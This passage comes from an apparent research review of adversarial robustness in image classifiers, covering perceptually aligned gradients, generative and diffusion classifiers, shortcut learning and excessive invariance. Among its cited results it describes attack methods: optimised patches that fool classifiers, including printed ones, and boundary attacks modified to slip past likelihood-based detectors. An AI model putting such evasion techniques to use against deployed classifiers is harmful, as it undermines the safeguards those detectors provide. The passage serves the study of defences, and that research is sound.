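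They then attacked the networks with a far larger budget than usual. For every network, they allowed an ℓ2 change of 4.7 on CIFAR-10, fifteen times the 0.314 used in training, and 40 on the ImageNet subset, compared with 1 in training. The attacked images still looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but they often looked like pictures of another class for robust networks. This also makes gradient masking a less likely explanation of the robustness, because masked gradients would not lead an attack to recognisable pictures.

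Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one step further inside. They studied the activations in the last layer before the output, which they call the representation R(x). If it captured what people see in an image, two images with nearly the same representation should look alike. To test this, they took a starting image x₁ and an unrelated target x₂ and searched for the change δ that minimises

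‖ R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂) ‖₂

The latent attack on autoencoders can be applied to a classifier by searching for a change to an image x₁ that gives it the internal code of another image, x₂. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search succeeded while leaving x₁ looking almost the same. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the changed image resembled x₂ in its main features, though it was not an exact copy.

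Several controls support this result. The search recovered the target whether it started from other photographs or from random noise, and it also worked when the target was a structured random pattern or came from a class absent from the training data. A more serious worry is that the result only reflects the robust network's training, which rewards resistance to small changes. Engstrom and colleagues therefore limited the size of δ and measured how close the search could get. A small change to the image was enough to match the target's representation in the ordinary network, but the robust network required a limit far larger than the training budget. The effect therefore extends well beyond the region in which training enforced robustness.

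Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximise a single entry of the representation. With the robust network, the same recognisable content appeared whatever the starting image, and it also appeared in the test photographs that most strongly activated that entry. With the ordinary network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Researchers often improve such pictures by building assumptions about natural images into the search. Engstrom and colleagues used no such assumptions, and objected that they make it hard to tell what the network itself contributes.

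The robust network labelled 57.90% of clean images in the full ImageNet correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network. Under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3, it labelled 35.16% correctly, compared with 0.13% for the ordinary network.

### Why robustness might favour patterns people use

Tsipras and colleagues explain these results by how adversarial training works. It trains a model to give the same answer across every change within the budget, and testers choose budgets too small to change a person's answer. The model therefore learns to ignore changes that people ignore, and it can't depend on patterns that such changes would erase. As a result, they argue, "robust models will be more aligned with human vision than standard models". Engstrom and colleagues call this a "human prior", an assumption about human vision that the designer builds in by choosing the budget.

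This argument covers only what a model ignores, so the patterns that survive small changes could still include many that people don't use. The argument also can't be specific to adversarial training, because Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found equally suggestive pictures with randomised smoothing. This method makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the input.

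In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a more general account. Very few of the possible pixel grids look like photographs, and researchers often picture those that do as a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, inside the space of all grids. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slightly different pose, move along the surface, while others, such as speckle, move off it. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if only a small share of its sensitivity to noise comes from noise that moves off the surface.

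For very small random noise u, the output f changes by about ∇f · u. Squaring this and averaging over noise with variance σ² gives σ²‖∇f‖² for noise in all directions, and σ²‖∇f_off‖² for the part that leaves the surface. The off-manifold share of the sensitivity is then

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. If a gradient has length 3 along the surface and length 1 off it, both shares are 1/10. A classifier that ignores speckle therefore has little speckle in its gradient.

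Suppose a task is to tell cats from dogs, and the backgrounds have nothing to do with the label. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely in the informative part of the image, here the animal. They suggest that robust training moves real networks towards this ideal. Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, but a classifier needs sensitivity along the surface to tell its training images apart. It doesn't need sensitivity off the surface, so training can remove that with little harm to classification.

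Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Without robust training, ResNet-18 networks were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As the training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With too much weight, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most readable at an intermediate level of robustness, which would not be expected from the argument about shared insensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect. They also point out that if the whole image carries information about the label, even the best classifier's gradient would highlight all of it.

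*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also links robustness to human perception. It estimates the dimension, or number of independent directions, of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a concept. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, which should make those sets harder to reach by accident from an unrelated image. Images drawn from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise.

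### Probes on models of the brain

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict how areas of the brain respond to pictures. They feed images to a trained network, take the activations of one layer, and fit a linear formula that turns them into the response a brain scanner measured at one small location. Many networks now predict these responses about equally well, so accuracy alone can't show which resembles the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used perturbations to tell the networks apart in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*.

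They built such models from 14 existing networks and from adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, using brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. They focused on brain areas that respond mainly to faces, scenes or bodies. Perturbations too faint for people to notice drastically changed the ordinary models' predictions, while shuffled noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Perturbations that disrupted one ordinary model had little effect on the others. The models were therefore sensitive to different changes, and the brain is unlikely to be sensitive to all of them. Perturbations made on the robust models had more effect on other models, especially other robust ones. This may be partly because all the robust models share one architecture.

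At that small size, the perturbations of ordinary models were uninterpretable noise, and those of robust models were too weak to have much effect. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore fixed the effect instead and enlarged each perturbation until the predicted response had changed by a set amount. The robust models needed much larger perturbations, which changed the pictures in ways that matched what each area is known for:

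- Aimed at the face area, they made an image more or less face-like.
- Aimed at the scene area, they turned people into parts of the background when raising the predicted response, and blurred or erased scenery when lowering it.
- Aimed at the body area, they emphasised or removed body parts.

Images made on the ordinary models did not visibly change, even for the most robust of them.

Larger perturbations can contain more visible structure, so this comparison favours the robust models. Random noise of equal size transferred less well between models, but that control tests the perturbations' effect, not their appearance. The experiments by Tsipras and colleagues partly address this problem, because their ordinary classifiers still produced noise when allowed perturbations as large as those for the robust ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan people viewing the altered images, so it is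 still a prediction that a more face-like picture produces the expected response in a real face area.

### Judging by eye, and training for readable gradients

Much of this evidence depends on a person finding a picture meaningful. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), who support the view, acknowledge in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that readable gradients are a qualitative trait with no established measure. Critics can add that a network's gradients are partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. Adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves all predictions unchanged but adds ∇g to each score's gradient, which could then show almost anything.

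Class scores can be read as an implicit estimate of how probable an image is under each label. Srinivas and Fleuret also trained networks so that this estimate fit real images better, and the gradients became more structured and explanatory. Making the fit worse had the opposite effect. In one test on CIFAR-100, training for a better fit lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that readable gradients may describe this implicit generative model instead of how the classifier separates the classes.

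*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that robust classifiers' gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because adversarial training depends directly on them. This doesn't answer the example above, because adding g(x) to every score leaves the loss unchanged at every input, including attacked ones. Adversarial training therefore can't prevent it. A better reply is that Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss, which g does not affect.

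Supporters have also tested this view with measurements instead of human judgment. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked each image's pixels by gradient size. They made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked, then trained new networks on each. If gradients identify useful pixels, the networks trained on the first copy should be more accurate. Across four image datasets, this held reasonably well for the gradients of robust models but sometimes failed badly for those of ordinary models.

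Shah and colleagues then built images that each contained a handwritten digit, which set the label, and a meaningless square, with one placed above the other at random. Robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted the square, apparently because digits appeared in that position in other images.

Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of how to make an image more typical of its class. Their similarity measure was based on AlexNet's activations, so it still depends on a network, though it matches human judgements fairly well. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which classifiers whose gradients followed the image manifold more closely were more vulnerable to model inversion, where an attacker uses a model to reconstruct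 private training data. This is a different kind of evidence because the success of an attack doesn't depend on whether the gradients look right to anyone.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports mixed results from a test with human participants. People classified images optimised to excite units of a robust ResNet-50, and judging by these images alone, robust training seemed very effective. The experiment also used images altered as far as possible at a given layer while the unit's response stayed the same. These images became less readable at deeper layers, and the robust network's advantage over the ordinary one shrank. People may recognise what a unit responds to most strongly without recognising everything that produces the same response.

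Ganz and colleagues tested whether training for readable gradients also brings robustness. They added a term to the ordinary loss that rewarded gradients for pointing in the same direction as a reference, and used no attacked images. One crude reference pointed from each image towards a single arbitrary training image of the class in question. A better one came from a diffusion model:

∇ log p(y | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | y) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

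Here xₜ is a noisy version of the image. The right-hand side subtracts the model's estimate without a label from its estimate with one, leaving the direction that makes the image look more like class y. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks had these accuracies:

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
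| Gradients aimed at one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients aimed by a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training networks to have readable gradients made them much more robust, which suggests that readability is more than cosmetic. But most of the gain against ℓ2 attacks came from a reference that points at one arbitrary picture of a cat, which is a poor model of how people recognise cats. The benefit may come more from tying gradients to real images, as the manifold account would suggest, than from readability itself. The quality of the reference mattered much more for a vision transformer, another type of network, where the crude version reached 15.47% against ℓ2 attacks and the diffusion version 61.02%. An adaptive attack might lower all these figures.

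### Feature-level patches as a discovery tool

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used perturbations to find out what an ordinary classifier had learned. Pixel-level attacks are a poor guide because the changes look like noise. They therefore searched the internal activations of BigGAN, the image generator that also supplied Dunn and colleagues' changes of shape and colour. In the most successful version, the generator produces a square patch, which covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The search looks for the change δ to the generator's activations that minimises the average, over many photographs, patch positions and distortions such as blur and rotation, of

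cross-entropy( C(photograph with patch), target class ) + penalty

where C is the classifier under attack. Averaging forces the search to find a feature that works in many settings. The basic penalty discourages fine, noisy patterns. Optional terms make the patch look realistic and resemble some definite class other than the target. For these terms, classifiers that had undergone adversarial training gave more interpretable patches, which fits the view that such classifiers learn more readable features.

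Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. The patches they found contained colourful circles, which suggested a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Blue objects made it label Indian elephants as African ones. Other patches indicated that it associated barbershops with the stripes of barber's poles, which is sensible, and bikinis with a particular type of skin, which is harmful.

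Using a generator raises the same problem that Engstrom and colleagues saw in relying on assumptions about natural images. A patch from BigGAN will tend to look like something regardless of what the classifier has learned, and the classifier may be reacting to a hidden texture instead of the circles. The pasted photographs test this because they contain no optimised texture. If a person has misread the patch, the photograph should have no effect.

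Casper and colleagues also compared other ways of attacking and interpreting the classifier. Patches optimised pixel by pixel had fewer coherent objects and were the least effective at fooling it. Natural images of the target class, resized to patch size, gave a mean confidence in that class of only 0.0024, so the optimised patches did more than insert a small picture of the target. Images optimised from scratch to maximise the "fly" score contained little that resembled a traffic light. Those images show what is typical of flies in general, whereas the patch search can find features that make the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

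The patches also worked to a degree when printed. Casper and colleagues printed the ten most effective of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The classifier's mean confidence in the target class was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

These tests show that the associations exist but not how common they are. For most of the pasted-photograph attacks, the researchers made up to ten attempts to find a natural image that worked, and they displayed the six strongest results out of 50. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. A person still has to guess which real object a patch resembles, and the search can only find features that BigGAN can generate.

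## The view that generative classifiers are robust because they model the whole input

Some researchers hoped to make classifiers robust without adversarial training by changing what the classifiers have to learn. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. It can do this using only a few patterns that separate the labels. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given a label, so it has to account for every pixel. Altering a few faint patterns should therefore have less influence on its answer.

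Bayes' rule turns p(x|y) into a classification:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common label y is. The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x|y) · p(y). Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only labels and are equally common. If a photograph is 1,000 times more probable as a picture of a cat than as a picture of a dog, "cat" gets a probability of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

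The denominator, p(x), also helps, because a very low value marks an input as unusual. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, consider a cat picture altered until the classifier labels it a dog. If the generative model is perfect, the altered picture is either ambiguous or very improbable as a picture of a dog, and the classifier can reject improbable inputs.

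### Early results on handwritten digits

The first strong evidence came from MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) started from the weaknesses of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The network kept 88.79% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But when Schott and colleagues measured the change by its overall length or by the number of altered pixels, perturbations as small as those that fool an undefended network also fooled this one. It also labelled unrecognisable images as digits with high certainty.

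Schott and colleagues' alternative, called analysis by synthesis, trains one variational autoencoder per digit. To classify an image, the program searches for the code with which each autoencoder best reproduces it, trying 8,000 random codes per digit and improving the best one in 50 gradient steps. It then picks the digit whose autoencoder comes closest. Schott and colleagues used the encoder only in training because an attacker could fool it. If the image is improbable under all ten digits, a small constant in the formula spreads the probability evenly over them.

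This design gives a guarantee that is easy to derive if one leaves out a penalty for unusual codes. Let d_y be the distance from the image to the closest reconstruction under the correct digit, and d_c the distance under the closest rival. A perturbation of length ε can raise d_y by at most ε and lower d_c by at most ε. The label therefore can't change while

ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

With distances of 2 and 6, no perturbation shorter than 2 works. The guarantee assumes that the search really finds the closest reconstructions.

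Schott and colleagues tested the model with many attacks, including one designed for it. The model set a new state of the art for perturbations measured by their overall size (Euclidean length) or by the number of pixels changed. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, Mądry and colleagues' network did better at 0.3, and a version of the new model that rounds pixels to black or white did better at 0.35. Most successful perturbations visibly moved the digit towards another one.

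Li and colleagues also tested photographs, using only the airplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the best of four generative designs kept 83.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, and the others kept about 68%. The generative designs were generally more robust than comparable discriminative networks, but none of the discriminative networks had undergone adversarial training. On MNIST at 0.3, the best design kept only 29.7% accuracy, far below the 88.79% of Mądry and colleagues' network. Rejecting improbable images caught the MNIST attacks at budgets of 0.3 and above, where the changes were already easy to see, but it missed visible changes of 0.1 on the airplanes and frogs.

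The approach did not scale to all ten CIFAR-10 classes, where two of the fully generative designs classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues then applied generative classifiers to the features of VGG16, a standard image network, which raised accuracy to about 90% and made the system more robust than VGG16 alone. But these classifiers model only the information that VGG16 retains, so the result gives little support to the argument from modelling the whole input. Li and colleagues also cautioned that generative classifiers would not resist every attack, since naive Bayes spam filters are generative and known to be fragile.

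### A near-perfect model that an attacker can still fool

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly perfect generative model need not be robust, so a better model would not necessarily make the argument work.

Generative classifiers might be expected to be robust because an undetected error has to lie where the model assigns high probability to both the image and the wrong label. If the model is close to the true distribution, such regions have little volume, and a small perturbation can reach them only from nearby inputs. But it doesn't follow that few inputs are at risk, because in high dimensions the volume within a short distance of a tiny region can be enormously larger than the volume of the region itself.

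Their counterexample uses annuli, or rings, which become hollow shells in many dimensions. Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the centre lies between a and b. Two equally common labels have the true distributions

p(x|0) = λ₁ · U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) · U(1, 1 + Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ · U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) · U(2, 3)

A small share of each label's points lies in an inner ball of radius 1. The rest of label 0 fills a thin shell around that ball, and the rest of label 1 a shell further out. The model q is exactly right about label 1. For label 0 it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell:

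q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ),  q(x|1) = p(x|1)

Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, Δ = 0.05, λ₁ is one in a thousand and λ₂ one in a million. The larger ball has 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of the inner ball, or about 1.5 × 10²¹. The model therefore puts almost none of label 0 in the inner ball, where the true share is 0.1%. This hardly shows in the usual measure of distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.02 nats in one direction and 0.0005 in the other. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms.)

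Inside the inner ball, however, the model makes label 1 about 10¹⁵ times more probable than label 0, when label 0 is actually 1,000 times more probable than label 1. Nearly half of all data points lie in the thin shell, and the model labels them correctly. An attacker can move any of them into the ball with a perturbation of at most 0.05. The correct label is still 0, but the model switches to 1 with near certainty. Rejecting improbable inputs doesn't help, because the move makes the point about 10¹⁵ times more probable under the model.

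Fetaya and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the same construction works for any Δ and any level of agreement between model and truth. They point out that the weakness comes from the geometry of the data, however the model is trained. Their proof rules out a general guarantee of robustness, but it doesn't show that photographs are arranged like the data in the construction.

### How little the label contributes to an image's probability

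A simpler problem affects real models. Suppose a ten-way classifier is to give the correct label a probability of 99.999%. The logarithm of p(x|y) for that label must exceed the others by a certain gap, and it is enough if

gap ≥ ln(10) + ln(0.99999 / 0.00001) = 2.3 + 11.5 = 13.8 nats

Fetaya and colleagues put the figure at "about 6", which is the same sum in base-10 logarithms.

The CIFAR-10 models needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image, or roughly 7,500 nats per image. Attaching the wrong label changes the log-likelihood by about 0.2%, much less than it varies from one image to the next. A detector that looks for improbable pairs of image and label therefore can't pick out the wrong label, even when the classifier is almost certain of the right one.

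Training for likelihood does little to teach a model what the labels mean because, by the same arithmetic, a model that ignores the label completely loses only ln(10), or 2.3 nats, per image. Fetaya and colleagues used flow models, which turn an image into a code by reversible steps, so the image's probability can be calculated exactly. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 56.8% accuracy when trained for likelihood alone. Giving the label extra weight raised accuracy to between 83% and 84% but lowered the likelihood somewhat.

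A generative classifier models the whole image, but most of what it models is nearly the same under every label and cancels out in Bayes' rule. Its prediction depends on the small part that differs between labels, which an attacker may be able to change.

### Attacks on flow models

Fetaya and colleagues tested this with a boundary attack, which needs only the classifier's decisions. It starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original while the labels still differ. They modified the attack so that a rejected image counted as a failure, and started it from a real image of the target class. An attack succeeded if it ended within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 from the original on MNIST, or 33/255 on CIFAR-10.

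The boundary attack modified to evade the detector never succeeded on MNIST but always succeeded on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 detector missed every attack even though it rejected about 21% of genuine test photographs. A gradient attack, also modified to evade the detector, fooled the CIFAR-10 classifiers in at least 99% of cases but escaped detection in only 3% to 6%. A tester who used only that attack would have thought the detector worked. The modified boundary attack's failure on MNIST does not prove robustness, because the unmodified version got past both the classifier and the detector in 36% to 43% of cases there.

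Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes, in steps from one to the other. On MNIST, the blends were much less probable under the model than real digits, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the rejection threshold at every step. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs stayed above it, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than real photographs. An attack on CIFAR-10 can therefore move an image from one class to another without the model ever rejecting it.

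They traced this to image detail unrelated to the label. Once the digit is known, most pixels of an MNIST image are easy to predict, whereas a cat can be anywhere in a photograph and in any pose. To check, they pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The classifier still reached 98% accuracy, but it now assigned blended images as high a probability as real ones, as on CIFAR-10. Success on plain digits is therefore weak evidence of success on photographs.

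### Diffusion classifiers

Flow models of 2019 were much weaker than later image generators, and in 2023 several groups began to use diffusion models as classifiers. A diffusion model doesn't give p(x|y) directly, but its denoising error can stand in for it. The program adds known noise ε to the image, has the model estimate that noise under each label in turn, and compares the errors over many noise levels t:

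p(y|x) ≈ exp(−E_y) / Σ exp(−E_y′),  where E_y = average of w_t · ‖ ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε ‖²

The sum runs over all labels y′. Here x_t is the noisy image, ε_θ is the model's estimate, and w_t is a weight for each noise level. If the picture shows a cat, the estimate should be most accurate when the label is "cat".

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) calculated that a generative classifier using an optimal diffusion model would have 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But they defined "optimal" over the training and test images together, so this ideal model already contains the original of every image an attacker might change. The trained model was far from that ideal.

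They therefore added a clean-up step. Before classification, the program moves the image by at most 8/255 per pixel towards something the diffusion model finds more probable, without using any label. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images they measured these accuracies, where the attacks had a budget of 8/255 per pixel:

| Classifier | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% |
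| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| Clean-up step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% |
| Clean-up step, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% |
| Adversarially trained network | 93.36% | 70.90% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the view that modelling the input is enough for robustness. The fourth row suggests that most of the gain in robustness came from the clean-up step, which works nearly as well when used before a discriminative classifier. That step depends on a good model of images, so the generative model matters, but more for repairing the input than for comparing labels.

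### Comparison with adversarially trained models

Chen and colleagues used approximate gradients to get the 75.67% figure, which is higher than the adversarially trained network's 70.90%. Computing exact gradients through all five optimisation steps of the clean-up needed too much memory. They could do so only for a version with a single step, which kept 69.53% accuracy, slightly less than the adversarially trained network. The approximate method gave almost the same figure for that version, 69.92%, which is some reason to trust it for five steps.

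Adversarially trained models have since caught up. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scores 75.28% at the same budget and 93.6% on clean images, where the diffusion classifier with clean-up scores 89.85%. On a sample of 512 images, chance moves a figure by about two points, so the two are level under attack and the adversarially trained model is ahead on clean images. It also needs much less computation to run. The diffusion classifier's largest remaining advantage is on kinds of change that adversarial training did not cover. When an attack slightly warped the image, it kept 89.45% accuracy with clean-up, while the four networks adversarially trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes fell to about 5% or less. A network trained with a variant called perceptual adversarial training kept 39.65%.

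The RobustBench leaderboard does not list such systems because their clean-up step uses both randomness and optimisation loops at test time. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the leaderboard excludes defences that use either, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes more care and computation. For example, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of a frozen diffusion model, which adds random noise to each image. They measured up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the best adversarially trained networks. Huang and colleagues re-tested a version first credited with 46.0%, averaged out the randomness, and found 17.3%.

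Diffusion models still contribute to robustness, now mostly during training. The strongest adversarially trained networks learn from millions of images generated by diffusion models. While training a classifier on attacked images, Huang and colleagues pulled its activations towards those of a frozen diffusion model. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, this raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%.

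One of their controls supports the generative view. They replaced the diffusion model that guided the classifier with a network of the same design, trained on the same noisy images but only to classify them. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's robust accuracy was 62.62% with this replacement, 64.09% with the diffusion model, and 63.35% with no guide. Learning to reconstruct images therefore seems to produce useful features beyond those gained from training on noisy images. The effect is small, however, and the finished classifier is discriminative.

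### Shortcuts

The same argument makes a prediction about shortcuts, patterns that go with a label in the training data but not in general. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that a discriminative classifier can fit most training examples with a shortcut and then has little left to learn from them. A generative classifier has to go on modelling the rest of the image. They trained both kinds from scratch on five benchmarks and measured accuracy on the worst-served group of examples or, for Camelyon, on data from a new source:

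| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method tried | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type, usually matched by the background) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair, with few blond men) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, tested on a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images, later years and other regions) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
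| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier led on all five tests, though only narrowly on CelebA. On CivilComments, its accuracy on ordinary test data was lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%. These tests involve no attacker, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that resistance to small perturbations doesn't carry over to shifts of this kind.

They also tested whether the benefit comes from modelling the input. Their text classifier for CivilComments is a language model that reads a label token and then predicts the comment, which gives p(x|y). With the label token moved to the end, the same network learns to predict the whole comment, p(x), and then the label, p(y|x). This version reached only 35.4% accuracy on the worst-served group, about the same as a network trained on the label alone (35.7%) and well below the generative classifier (61.4%). Modelling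 the whole input was not enough to produce the gain, which appeared only when the classifier compared the probability of the input under each label.

A small mathematical example from Li and colleagues suggests when this works. Each data point has a core feature that truly indicates the label, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. When the core feature varied little within each label, a simple generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while its discriminative counterpart needed thousands. When they made the core feature four times more variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on ordinary data and on the minority group. They conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that agree consistently with the label. Those features are often, but not necessarily, the core ones.

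These benefits may not extend to every type of generative classifier. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a classifier from an autoregressive image model, which predicts an image as a series of tokens from coarse to fine. On 100 ImageNet classes it nearly matched a diffusion classifier, at 89.32% against 90.30%, with 89 times less computation. On sketches of the same kinds of object, its accuracy fell to 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because both generative classifiers model p(x|y), Chen, Inouye and Gao suspect that the diffusion model's advantage comes from learning to remove noise.

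Modeling the whole input also has a drawback. In their model, noise too faint to see changed 69% of an image's tokens and noticeably shifted the image's probability. Averaging the probability over ten slightly noisy copies raised accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26%.

### Built-in explanations

A generative classifier can also show where its answer comes from. For each token of the image, Chen and colleagues compute

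log [ p(token | earlier tokens, label) / p(token | earlier tokens) ]

A high value means that the label makes this part of the image easier to predict. The difference between the values for two labels shows why the classifier preferred one of them, such as "little blue heron" over "goose". Summed over all tokens, these differences equal the gap in log-likelihood between the two labels, which is what the basic classifier compares. The explanation is therefore faithful in a way that most explanations added afterwards are not, although a token's share depends on which tokens came before it.

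Chen and colleagues scored these explanations by adding or removing tokens in order of importance and tracking the probability of the correct label. They also scored explanations from LIME and SHAP, two general tools for rating the parts of an input. For their final model, the built-in method scored 0.944 on the test that added tokens, where higher is better, against 0.939 for LIME and 0.902 for SHAP. It was also slightly better on the test that removed tokens. Before the last round of training, LIME was clearly better on both tests.

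Claims that such transparency makes these classifiers robust need careful definitions. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, combined VGG16 features with a generative classifier and report that interpretability and robustness go together. But two of their measures of interpretability, the size of the perturbation and the number of steps an attack needs, also measure robustness, so agreement was inevitable. A third measure, which does not depend on attacks, removes the 30% of pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, retrains the network and records the loss of accuracy. Their own model had the highest score, 0.74 against 0.48 for VGG16. However, the two lowest of the seven scores, 0.43 and 0.25, belonged to other generative classifiers, and the one with 0.43 had withstood attacks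 better than VGG16.

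## The view that robustness says little about how a model works

A classifier that outputs "3" for every image is perfectly stable. On MNIST, where the ten digits are about equally common, it is right on roughly 10% of test images, and it stays right on them under a perturbation of any size. This stability is no evidence that the model recognises digits or reasons about anything, because its output doesn't depend on the input.

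A model can have high robust accuracy without working the way people suppose. A robustness test covers a model's outputs on the test inputs and their near neighbours, and any mechanism that produces the right outputs there will pass. For example, a program could store every test image with its label and give a new image the label of the closest stored one. If images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, this program has 100% robust accuracy at budget ε, because an altered image lies within ε of its original and more than ε from every stored image with another label. Testers can rule out this program by keeping the test images secret, but other mechanisms are harder to rule out.

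The same problem arises when researchers infer a system's visual mechanisms from the tasks it can do. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. Earlier work had suggested that some visual reasoning tasks need feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary, so success on those tasks does not show that a system uses it.

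### Ignoring changes that matter

Most perturbation tests look for changes that should not affect the answer but do. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a network ignores changes that would make a person give a different answer. They call such a network excessively invariant.

To find such changes, they built an image classifier that can also run in reverse. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 entries, z_s, are the scores for the 1,000 classes, and the classifier uses only these to decide. The rest, z_n, hold everything else about the image. Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from image A and the rest from image B, then ran the network backwards:

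x_new = F⁻¹( z_s from A, z_n from B )

The new picture necessarily gets the same 1,000 scores as A, but it looks like B. This method could pair almost any content with any set of scores. The classifier was reasonable for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 30.43% for the standard ResNet-18. A gradient search produced the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that, unlike the first classifier, can't run in reverse, although the scores matched only approximately.

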